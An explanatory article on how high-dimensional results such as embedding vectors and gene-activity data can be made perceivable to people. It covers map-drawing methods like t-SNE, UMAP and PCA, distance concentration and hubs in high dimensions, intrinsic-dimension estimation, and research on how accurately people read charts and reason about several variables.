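# Augmenting Human Intelligence with AI: Turning High-Dimensional Results into Forms People Can Perceive

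## Patterns found in thousands of dimensions and people who see in three

Augmenting human intelligence means using a machine to make a person better at a task, rather than having the machine do it for them. In machine learning, programs fit themselves to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These programs find patterns among hundreds or thousands of quantities at once, while a person looking at a chart can take in two or three. This complicates augmentation, because people can learn from such a pattern only after somebody converts it into a form they can see or read. Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern this conversion preserves.

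*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of drawing data with many variables, using 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. A language model had turned each paragraph into a list of 768 numbers, and together the lists form a table of about 373 million numbers. Paragraphs about related subjects tend to get similar lists, so the table contains whatever patterns the model learned about which texts belong together, but nobody can discover those patterns by reading the numbers.

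The clearest pictures came from two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, which draw each paragraph as a dot. The dots gather into clumps on recognisable topics such as video games, mathematics and the countries of the world. For the UMAP picture, a second language model generated a title for each clump from samples of its paragraphs.

These pictures are informative, but most of their fine detail is wrong. De Bodt and colleagues checked how many of each paragraph's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its ten nearest dots. The t-SNE picture kept 26% of them and the UMAP picture 8%, so a reader who uses either picture to find the paragraphs closest to a given one will mostly find the wrong ones. Both pictures still preserve some real structure, because a random scatter of nearly half a million dots would have kept practically none of the neighbours.

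### Points, distances and models

The length, width and height of a turtle's shell fix a point in ordinary space, so 48 turtles make a cloud of 48 points. A 1960 plot of 48 turtle shells is the earliest flat plot of its kind that de Bodt and colleagues could identify in their review. Each measured quantity is a variable, each turtle is a data point, and the number of variables is the dimension of the space. Another dataset in the review describes mouse brain cells by the activity of 45,768 genes, so each cell is a point in a space of 45,768 dimensions, which nobody can picture.

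Distance carries over too. Subtract one point's coordinates from the other's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2+(x_2-y_2)^2+\dots+(x_n-y_n)^2}$$

This is Pythagoras's theorem with more terms, and it works the same way for 768 coordinates as for 3. For text, many people prefer to treat each list of numbers as an arrow from the origin and compare the angle between two arrows. De Bodt and colleagues scaled every arrow to length one, so distance and angle give each paragraph the same neighbours. This is because $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle, so a smaller angle means a smaller distance.

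The lists themselves come from a trained model. A model in this sense is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, and training is the process of nudging those numbers until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the formula consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the values from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The list of numbers by which a trained model represents an input is an embedding vector. A two- or three-dimensional picture made from such vectors is a map. (Many papers, confusingly, use "embedding" for both.)

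A vector of 768 numbers is modest by current standards. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) lists 768 dimensions for Google's early language model BERT, 1,536 for typical OpenAI embedding models and up to 3,072 for Google's Gemini.

A turtle's second coordinate is the width of its shell, but the second coordinate of a paragraph's embedding vector has no name, because training produced it and no one chose it to measure anything. This difference matters as much as the number of dimensions. Reducing the vector's 768 coordinates to two still leaves both unnamed. A person facing the Wikipedia table therefore has two problems, too many coordinates and no labels on them, and a method that solves one may not help with the other.

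### Machines that help people think

The hope that computers could help people see patterns predates today's high-dimensional data. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting. Of his plots in general he wrote: "When the graphs were finished, the relations were obvious at once." He once had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, no two of which had measured noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the data and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

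He acknowledged that he was the study's only subject. He used it to propose a division of labour in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while machines did the routine work in between, including plotting. He expected this arrangement to be temporary because machines might well outdo the brain at most things eventually, but he thought the partnership could last 10 years or 500 before then.

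Licklider's graphs related a couple of quantities to each other, so once someone had drawn them, he could see the relationships. With 768 quantities, there is no obvious graph to draw.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) named the aim and defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, to comprehend it as far as that person needs, and to find solutions. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, listed gains in comprehension separately from gains in solutions. He also held that people can never understand complex situations by inspecting them directly with their senses. They rely instead on four kinds of aid: artifacts, language, methods, and training in the use of the other three. A computer display is only one artifact, and on Engelbart's account a new artifact achieves little until people develop the concepts and habits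 that go with it.

On this view, the combination of the trained person and the tools becomes more intelligent. Engelbart said explicitly that he did not mean raising anyone's native intelligence. Whether the person learns anything they would keep without the computer depends on the tool.

Half a century later, Carter and Nielsen (2017) applied the idea to machine learning in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They contrasted using a computer to get answers, which they call outsourcing cognition, with using it to supply new representations and operations that people absorb into their own thinking. Their main example is a tool for designing typefaces. A letter drawn on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce such a letter from 40. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the 40-number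 lists of some bold fonts, subtracts the average for some non-bold fonts, and adds a little of the difference to the list for the font being edited.

The user moves a control and watches letters change, without ever seeing the 40-dimensional space. The changes follow some of the conventions of good type design. For example, as an "A" gets heavier, its crossbar shifts down to keep the enclosed white triangle open, though nobody programmed this behavior. The tool also has defects, such as a capital "Q" that often loses its tail. A deeper shortcoming, which Carter and Nielsen admitted, is that the rule about white space stays implicit in the network and the interface does not state it. They judged that their examples had barely begun to make such principles explicit.

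The interface designer Bret Victor was sympathetic to Engelbart's aims but opposed Carter and Nielsen's proposal in a reply (*Is this the civilization we really want?*, 2017) to a draft of their essay. Among other things, he objected to their claim that augmentation and AI had often competed for money and talent. He could not think offhand of any researcher torn between the two or of any funding that moved from one to the other.

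### The problem as stated in medicine

Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist at the Medical University of Graz, works on tools for doctors and biologists, whose data can include the activity of thousands of genes per patient. In *Knowledge Discovery and interactive Data Mining in Bioinformatics*, Holzinger, Dehmer and Jurisica (2014) traced the path of such data from collection to a human decision. They wrote that, at the last step, results that algorithms obtain in high-dimensional spaces must be mapped back to ℝ², the flat plane, because people have difficulty comprehending higher dimensions. They defined visualization as this mapping and added that it "always suffers the danger of modelling artefacts", meaning patterns that come from the procedure rather than the data.

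They worried as much about the people who would use the results as about the mathematics. By their account, a doctor in a public hospital has an average of five minutes to make a decision, and hospitals rarely used the sophisticated displays that already existed. The grand challenge they named was to make data both useful to and usable by the end user.

By 2017 neural networks had overtaken older methods on many tasks, and people were complaining that the models, as well as the data, were hard to understand. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) wrote in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* that the best-performing methods are often the least transparent, and that the methods that give a clear explanation are less accurate. They wanted AI to strengthen human intelligence, so that in time the two together could do things neither could do alone. In the same month, Holzinger,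 Malle and colleagues (2017) applied this aim to pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, in *Towards the Augmented Pathologist*. They also noted that a learning algorithm needs many thousands of examples, while a human expert often has only a few cases to go on.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept into "a domain that the human can make sense of". Holzinger and Biemann's paper borrowed this definition to describe what bridging the gap would take, paraphrasing the domain as one that the human expert can "perceive and comprehend". Images and texts are such domains because people can look at or read them, but abstract vector spaces are not. Montavon and colleagues give word embedding vectors as an example of such a space.

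The definition fits the Wikipedia case well, because a person can't make sense of the vectors but can make sense of a map with topic names on it. It is also lenient, since a map that put every paragraph in the wrong place would still be a picture a person could look at. When they discuss particular techniques, Montavon and colleagues also ask that the image or text standing in for a concept represent that concept, but this condition is much harder to check.

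### Perceiving, understanding and using

The phrase "perceive and comprehend" combines two different things, and using a result is a third. People perceive a result when they pick out the pattern with their senses, such as by seeing a clump of dots. They understand it when they know what the pattern consists of, well enough to say where a new paragraph would appear and why. They use it when it helps them do a task better than they could without it, such as finding articles that an editor has filed under the wrong heading.

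Seeing a pattern, understanding it and using it are often separate events. With Licklider's graphs they all happened within seconds, which may be why they are easy to treat as one. Someone can use the font tool well without knowing the rule about white space. Someone can also see a gap between two clumps on a map and conclude that the two groups differ sharply, when the drawing method produced the gap. A doctor could understand a display perfectly and still have no use for it, if reading it takes ten minutes and the decision has to be made in five.

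People can also understand a model to different degrees. Montavon and colleagues sought what they call functional understanding, a grasp of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and did not address its internal mechanism. Someone with only functional understanding may predict the model well on familiar cases but not foresee where it will fail.

Perceiving a pattern, understanding a model, and using a result each require different evidence. To test whether people perceive a pattern, researchers can show them a display and ask what they see. To test whether they understand a model, researchers can ask them to predict its output on new inputs. Testing whether they can use a result requires comparing their work with and without it.

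### Three claims to test

The case for pessimism about this rests on three claims that people tend to assert together, though one can be false while the others hold.

Nobody can see a fourth spatial axis at right angles to the usual three, but people can recognise patterns in data with thousands of dimensions. A letter on Carter and Nielsen's grid is a point in 4,096 dimensions, and anyone who can read recognises it at a glance, because the numbers form a picture and human vision is very good at pictures. The limit on what people can take in therefore depends on the form in which the numbers arrive, not simply on how many there are. Being unable to see a fourth axis doesn't mean that every result has to be plotted as dots on a plane.

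Reducing data to fewer dimensions doesn't always lose information, and whether a loss matters depends on the question. If all the data points lay on a flat sheet inside the larger space, two coordinates would record them exactly. The number of independent directions in which data actually vary, called their intrinsic dimension, is often far below the number of recorded variables, which is why 40 numbers can come close to reproducing a letter of 4,096 pixels. But it is seldom as low as two. In the Wikipedia data, the best flat two-dimensional projection captures only 6.6% of the total variance, the standard measure of how widely the points spread. The t-SNE map shows fairly well what topics the collection covers, but it is a poor guide for finding the ten most similar paragraphs.

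**More accurate models are often harder to understand.** This trade-off has little to do with the number of variables. A neural network with ten inputs may be impossible to follow, while a short list of rules may use only three variables out of ten thousand. Holzinger and colleagues wrote that the trade-off occurs "often", and they cited a counterexample from medicine, a readable model by Caruana and colleagues that was about as accurate as the best unreadable ones. How common such cases are matters a great deal in practice, because a hospital with an equally accurate readable model can simply read it. Otherwise, the hospital must either accept more errors or rely on a second-hand explanation, which may be wrong, of a model its doctors cannot follow.

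## What high dimension does to distance, neighbours and variance

If points are scattered at random in two or three dimensions, some pairs are close together and others are far apart. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly every pair is about the same distance apart. This effect, called distance concentration, causes trouble for any method that finds patterns by checking which points are close to each other, as most methods for drawing maps of data do.

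### Why random points end up equally far apart

The effect is easiest to derive on a sphere of radius one. The Wikipedia vectors that de Bodt and colleagues mapped also lie on such a sphere.

Let $x$ and $y$ be two points chosen at random on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Their inner product, $x\cdot y$, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Because both vectors have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating the sphere changes neither the inner product nor the distribution of the points, so we can rotate it until $y$ lies on the first axis. The inner product is then the first coordinate of $x$.

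That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. The squares of all $d$ coordinates of $x$ add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far values stray from their average, is the square root of that:

$$\text{standard deviation of } x\cdot y=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

The distance follows from $\|x-y\|^2 = 2-2\,x\cdot y$. When $d$ is large, the inner product is close to zero, so the distance is close to $\sqrt 2$, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2d}$.

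| Dimension | Standard deviation of the inner product | Distance between two random points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a circle) | 0.71 | 1.27 ± 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.33 ± 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.41 ± 0.07 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 1.414 ± 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.414 ± 0.022 |

Two random points on a circle of radius 1 can be anywhere from 0 to 2 apart, and distances across that whole range are common. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, about 95% of pairs are between 1.37 and 1.46 apart.

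An inner product near zero also means an angle near 90 degrees, so random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). In 1,000 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is 90 degrees, give or take 1.8. At most 1,000 directions in that space can all be exactly at right angles to one another. But among a million random directions, even the pair furthest from a right angle would typically be off by only about 13 degrees.

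In high dimensions, distances between random points cluster around their average, and not only on spheres. A squared distance is a sum of one contribution per coordinate, and when the contributions are independent, large and small ones tend to cancel out. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a bell curve along every axis. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25 and none is below 20. For 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length one, *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives a median distance to the nearest point of 1.97, about two-thirds of the average distance between points, which is 2.87.

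### When "nearest neighbour" loses its meaning

Many search systems turn an image or a text into a vector and return the stored items whose vectors are nearest. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), asked when this makes sense. They called a search unstable if most of the data lie less than $(1+\varepsilon)$ times as far away as the nearest point, where $\varepsilon$ is some small margin. Then they proved a theorem. Let $D$ be the distance from the search point to a random data point, and $E[D]$ its average. If the variance of $D/E[D]$ shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, then

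$$\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}}\to 1$$

with a probability that approaches certainty. The farthest point is then hardly farther than the nearest, and searches become unstable however small the margin.

The theorem describes a limit, and simulations showed how soon the effect appears. With a million random points in one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions that ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and in 20 dimensions the farthest point was only four times as far away. In one simulation, the ratio fell almost exactly as it did for independent variables, even though all the variables were correlated.

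Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001), found that relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, gave more contrast than ordinary distance in 97% of their 20-dimensional trials with ten random points. But it loses contrast at the same rate. By their formula for two random points, its advantage is a fixed factor of about 1.3, which offsets little of the loss in a thousand dimensions.

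A computer can still rank a point at distance 1.40 ahead of one at 1.41, but the difference may not reflect anything real. When many points are almost equally close, a little noise in the data can change which one is nearest.

Researchers disagree about how serious distance concentration is. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* treats it as a fundamental limitation, because several different random distributions lost contrast in the same pattern once standardised. *The Curse Revisited* (2021), however, models data as a true signal plus noise and concludes that concentration is the wrong test of whether distances are meaningful, because neighbours can remain correct even when noise makes up most of every distance.

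For example, suppose two kinds of item have centres 20 units apart in 300 dimensions, and every coordinate has added noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two items of the same kind will be about 24.5 apart and two of different kinds about 31.6, each give or take roughly 1. Noise accounts for most of both distances, but because distances concentrate, it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so an item's nearest neighbours will almost all be of its own kind.

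Beyer and colleagues had allowed for data that form tight clusters. When the search point falls inside a cluster, that cluster is easy to distinguish from the rest of the data, but the points within it are still hard to tell apart by distance. They therefore recommended returning the whole cluster instead of a single nearest point. This is relevant to the Wikipedia maps, which show topics well but individual neighbours badly. De Bodt and colleagues note that distances in that dataset tend to be similar, so some of the neighbours that the maps lost may have been only slightly closer than other points in the original data.

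### Hubs

High dimension also makes neighbour counts uneven. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counts how often each point appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is $k$, because every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours. In three dimensions most counts are near the average. In high dimensions a few points, called hubs, have very high counts, and other points have a count of zero.

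They measured the imbalance using skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few values are far above the rest. For 10,000 points drawn from a bell curve along every axis, with $k=5$, skewness was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

Hubs are points that happen to lie a little closer to the centre of the data than most. In 100 dimensions, a typical point from this distribution is about 10 units from the centre, give or take 0.7, and on average about 14.1 from the other points. A point only 8.6 from the centre is on average about 13.2 from the others. That gap of 0.9 is about as large as the spread in distances from any one point, so the more central point gets onto many more nearest-neighbour lists. In three dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are right beside it, and how central a point is hardly affects how many lists it gets onto. Radovanović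 and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a point's distance from the centre and the number of lists it appears on was −0.05 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

Hubs also turn up in the vectors that current models produce. *GICDM* (2026) examined several image models and found the least hubness in DINOv2's vectors for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even there, the most popular 1% of images appeared on other images' lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images appeared on no list. Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of images would appear on no list. Someone exploring such a collection by clicking on "similar images" would keep seeing the same pictures and never reach a tenth of the collection.

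*Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) finds, however, that hubs speed up search programs that move from neighbour to neighbour towards a target. A hub can be a good point to pass through even if it has little in common with the points around it.

### Real data and intrinsic dimension

The main objection to these calculations is that they describe random points, while people collect data because they expect to find some order in them. Variables depend on one another. For example, a person's height largely determines their arm length, so recording both adds a coordinate without adding much freedom to vary.

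As an extreme example, Beyer and colleagues generated points on a flat plane and recorded them with up to 100 coordinates. The contrast between near and far points stayed as high as in two dimensions, however many coordinates they used. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) likewise reports that distances concentrate more slowly when variables are dependent.

Radovanović and colleagues tested this on 50 real datasets by shuffling the values within each variable, which preserved each variable's distribution but removed its dependence on the others. Hubness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional datasets. For 2,000 handwritten numerals described by 216 variables, hubness, measured by skewness, rose from 0.8 to 5.5. Shuffling did not change the number of variables, so the dependencies between them must have been keeping hubness lower.

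The data's intrinsic dimension therefore matters more than their ambient dimension, the number of coordinates used to record them. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines intrinsic dimension in terms of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface generalised to any dimension. A $d$-dimensional manifold can be described with $d$ coordinates around each of its points. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a spiral occupies three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near such a surface.

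Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced a way to estimate the intrinsic dimension from two distances per point. Let $r_1$ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest. If points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it falls within a smaller ball of radius $r_2/m$ is the ratio of the two volumes, which is $m^{-d}$. So

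$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>m\right)=m^{-d}$$

On a curve, half the points should have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a surface the fraction should be a quarter, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. The TWO-NN method computes the ratio of these two distances for every point and finds the dimension $d$ that best fits the results. The formula does not depend on how densely the points are packed, which is useful because real data are denser in some places than in others.

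In tests with 2,500 points, the estimate was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. It was only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional dataset with a few extremely remote points. Leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised it to 22.16, and Facco and colleagues made this exclusion their standard practice.

**Noise is a harder problem.** A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from a distance but has thickness under a microscope. Similarly, an estimate of a dataset's dimension depends on the scale at which the data were sampled. Facco and colleagues put 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. A sample of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. With larger samples, neighbours were so close together that noise dominated the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They advise repeating the estimate on samples of different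 sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant.

*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) shows how wrong an estimate can be without such a range. It tested TWO-NN on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension, recorded with 32 coordinates. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and a circle, whose dimension is 1, came out at 18.7. Noise is the likely cause. On a circle of radius one, 500 evenly spaced points are 0.013 apart, while noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates adds up to about 0.28, so the distances between neighbours reflected the noise almost entirely. The paper marks all its own measurements of intrinsic dimension as unreliable and draws no conclusions from them.

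Estimates of intrinsic dimension are therefore rough, but the published ones broadly agree. Radovanović and colleagues used a related method to estimate the intrinsic dimension of their 50 datasets. An ovarian cancer dataset with 15,154 variables came out at about 10, and a set of film reviews with 11,885 variables at about 55. Only three of the 50 came out below 3, and those three had at most ten variables each. *FUnc-SNE* (Lambert, Couplet and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that most datasets have an intrinsic dimension below the ambient one but still well above two or three. The objection is therefore right that nearest neighbours remain meaningful in many real datasets, but these datasets still have too many dimensions to draw.

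### Principal component analysis

The oldest standard way to reduce the number of coordinates is principal component analysis, or PCA, which dates from the early 20th century. It looks for the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. Suppose six patients each have three measurements:

| Patient | Measurements | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
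| A | 8, 8, 5 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 5 | −4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7, 3, 5 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |
| D | 3, 7, 5 | 0 | −2.83 | 0 |
| E | 5, 5, 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 5, 5, 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The calculation starts by centring the data, which means subtracting each variable's average. All three averages are 5, so patient A becomes (3, 3, 0) and patient E becomes (0, 0, 2).

Next comes the covariance matrix, a table of how the variables vary together. Each entry is the average product of two centred variables, and the entries on the diagonal are the variables' own variances:

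$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4.33&1.67&0\\1.67&4.33&0\\0&0&1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

The 1.67 shows that the first two measurements tend to rise and fall together, and the zeros show that the third has no such relation to either.

The matrix's eigenvectors are the directions that it stretches without turning. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1, 0) gives (6, 6, 0), which points in the same direction and is six times as long, so (1, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. The other two eigenvectors are (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 2.67, and (0, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 1.33. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to 10, so the three directions account for 60%, 26.7% and 13.3% of the total variance. These directions, ordered from largest variance to smallest, are the principal components.

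The last step is to scale each eigenvector to length one and project the data onto it. A patient's coordinate on each component is the inner product of the patient's centred values with its scaled eigenvector. Patient A's coordinate on the first component is $(3+3)/\sqrt2=4.24$. A map uses the first two coordinates and drops the third.

Among all flat projections onto a given number of dimensions, PCA keeps the most variance and gives the smallest squared error when someone reconstructs the original points from the projection. These two properties are equivalent by Pythagoras's theorem. A centred point's squared length equals the squared length of its part inside the plane plus its squared distance from the plane, so a projection that keeps more variance leaves less error.

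However, variance may not be what the user cares about. De Bodt and colleagues warn that it depends on the units of measurement. If the third measurement were in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values would be ten times as large and its variance a hundred times as large. The third direction would then become the first component, with 94% of the total variance, although the patients had not changed.

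PCA can also only use straight directions. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but no straight line represents it well, so PCA needs two components for it. Data on a curved surface can require many more components than their intrinsic dimension.

### What two components keep

De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to four real datasets and reported how much of the variance the first two components carried:

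| Dataset | Data points | Variables recorded | What went into the PCA | Variance in the first two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | 485,900 paragraphs | 768 | all 768 variables | 6.6% |
| Mouse brain | 23,800 cells | 45,768 genes | 50 components | 49.1% |
| Brain organoids | 20,300 cells | 32,856 genes | 50 components | 48.9% |
| Human genotypes | 3,450 people | about 54,000 genetic variants | all of those variants | 5.8% |

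(Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory.)

The cell datasets look far easier to flatten than the others in large part because of how the researchers prepared them. Following standard practice, they first kept only the genes whose activity varied most, 3,000 for the mouse cells and 1,000 for the organoids. They then used PCA to reduce these to 50 components, which kept 62.6% of the mouse variance and 60.2% of the organoid variance. The percentages in the table are shares of this remaining variance. The first two components carried about 31% of the variance in the selected genes for the mouse cells and 29% for the organoids, which is still several times the figure for Wikipedia.

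The first two components account for 6.6% of the variance, about 25 times the 0.26% that any two directions would account for if the Wikipedia vectors had no structure and varied equally in all 768 directions. But most of the structure must lie in the other components.

The percentage of variance a map keeps doesn't determine whether it is useful or accurate in detail. The genotype map keeps only 5.8%, but its main axes separate people with ancestry from Africa, Europe, South Asia and East Asia, because geographical distance is the largest single source of genetic variation in the data. The mouse map keeps 49.1% and clearly shows three major classes of cell, but it preserves only about 2% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. Large distances contribute most of the variance, so PCA can place whole classes correctly while scrambling the cells within them.

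**Points that overlap on a map may be far apart in the data.** Patients E and F have the same first and second coordinates, so a two-component map puts them in the same spot. In the original data they are 4 units apart, entirely along the third component. Patients C and E are 2.83 apart on the map but only 3.46 apart in the data, so they are closer to each other than E and F are. Someone reading the map would wrongly conclude that E resembles F more than it resembles C.

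The same thing happens in the genotype data. One group of people overlaps others in the first two components but separates from them along the third. De Bodt and colleagues therefore suggest looking at further components, and analysts commonly plot them in pairs. Plotting every pair takes three plots for three components, but would take 1,225 for the 50 components of the cell data.

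## What a person can read from a display

Showing every pair of 50 components takes 1,225 plots. How many of them an analyst needs depends on how much people can take in from each, which psychologists and statisticians have measured. For practical purposes, a pattern is human-perceivable if people looking at a display can report it correctly more often than by guessing. By that standard, people are good at comparing two values and bad at working out how five variables interact. They also see clusters of dots very easily, including ones that arose by chance.

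### Comparing two values

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the ways a graph can represent a number by how accurately they expected people to read each one. Position along a shared scale came first, followed by position on separate scales. Length, direction and angle came next, then area, then volume and curvature. Shading and colour saturation came last.

They then tested part of the ranking. In one experiment, 55 people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two marked bars or segments, and estimated at a glance what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts the marked pieces started from the same baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others the pieces were stacked on other segments at different heights, so people had to compare lengths. Cleveland and McGill discarded the answers of four people who had not followed the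 instructions, and the other 51 typically erred by about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. A second experiment compared bar charts with pie charts, using answers from 51 of its 54 participants. Typical errors were about 2 points for the bars and 4 for the angles of the pie. Neither experiment tested colour, so its place at the bottom of the ranking was only a hypothesis.

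Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar chart experiment online with 50 people per chart. People again judged position more accurately than length, but they judged angle no worse than length. Davis, Pu and colleagues, in *The Risks of Ranking*, collected 1,200 judgments from each of 109 people to see whether the average ranking holds for individuals. Bar charts were best on average, but 20–25% of people consistently did better with another kind of chart. They estimated that fewer than 40% of people share the standard order of bar chart first and pie chart second.

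The ranking also depends on the task. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, asked people to redraw two, four or eight values from memory. The earlier ranking did not hold even for two values, and the number of values affected accuracy about ten times as much as the way the chart showed them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, tested 105 people and found that area was among the worst ways to convey a number but the best for making an outlier noticeable in a tenth of a second. They caution that other cues in their pictures may have contributed to this.

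Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, argue that such rankings predict little about real charts, because people usually look at a scatterplot to see the shape of the whole cloud rather than to read off one dot. The paper's main example is the rainbow colour scale, which ranks low for showing quantities. When people had to find the odd one out among four coloured pictures, they did best with the rainbow scale if it differed in its overall distribution, and with shades of a single colour if it differed in a small local detail.

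This objection applies strongly to t-SNE and UMAP maps, whose axes don't measure anything. People can judge the dots' positions quite precisely, but that precision is of little use when most of a dot's nearest neighbours are wrong, as on the Wikipedia maps.

### Relating several variables

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference may be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If that difference between carrot and chocolate depends on whether the cakes have icing, there is a three-way interaction, which nobody can work out by considering the variables two at a time.

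In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured how many variables people can consider together by asking them to interpret interactions shown in bar graphs. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to interpreting data of this kind. The graphs showed made-up results on everyday topics, and participants had to choose the wording that correctly described each interaction. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 8 bars and a four-way interaction 16.

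People were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the limit.

**This is a limit on reasoning rather than on seeing.** The experiment compared one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions. Both take 16 bars and about the same number of words to describe, but people could solve the pair one problem at a time. The limit therefore applies to variables that people must consider jointly, and they may be able to manage a longer problem if it splits into parts.

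Working memory has a similar limit, which *The Magical Mystery Four* puts at three to five meaningful items for young adults. An expert may use prior knowledge to remember as one item what a beginner has to remember as several. People may not notice when a task exceeds the limit. UQ News (2005) reported Halford's warning that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision.

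Even four values can be too many if people don't know which ones to compare. In *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people small bar graphs for 15 seconds. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a phone battery that lasted longer on video calls than on audio-only calls. When the two bars that revealed the oddity were apart, 58% of viewers missed it, compared with 32% when the bars were side by side. In a four-bar graph of two children's heights, 44% failed to notice that one child had shrunk when the relevant bars were apart, and nobody missed it when they were adjacent.

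Four values form six pairs, but Boger and Franconeri suggest that people may judge only one relationship at a time. The layout of a display therefore influences which relationships people find, even when every value is visible.

### Showing many variables without reducing them

A designer can also show several variables in one display without dimensionality reduction. Perceptual Edge's *The Perceptual and Cognitive Limits of Multivariate Data Visualization* lists three ways to do this. The designer can give each variable its own visual attribute, use the same attribute for all of them, or draw many small graphs side by side.

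**Glyphs** are small symbols with a different attribute for each variable. In one well-known version, each data point becomes a cartoon face, with one variable setting the width of the mouth, another the slant of the eyebrows, and so on. A face has perhaps one or two dozen attributes, far fewer than 768. Cleveland and McGill pointed out that faces have a problem well before they run out of attributes, because people reading them must judge position, length, direction, area and curvature, and cannot directly see how two variables are related. They concluded that faces reveal little about the geometry of the point cloud.

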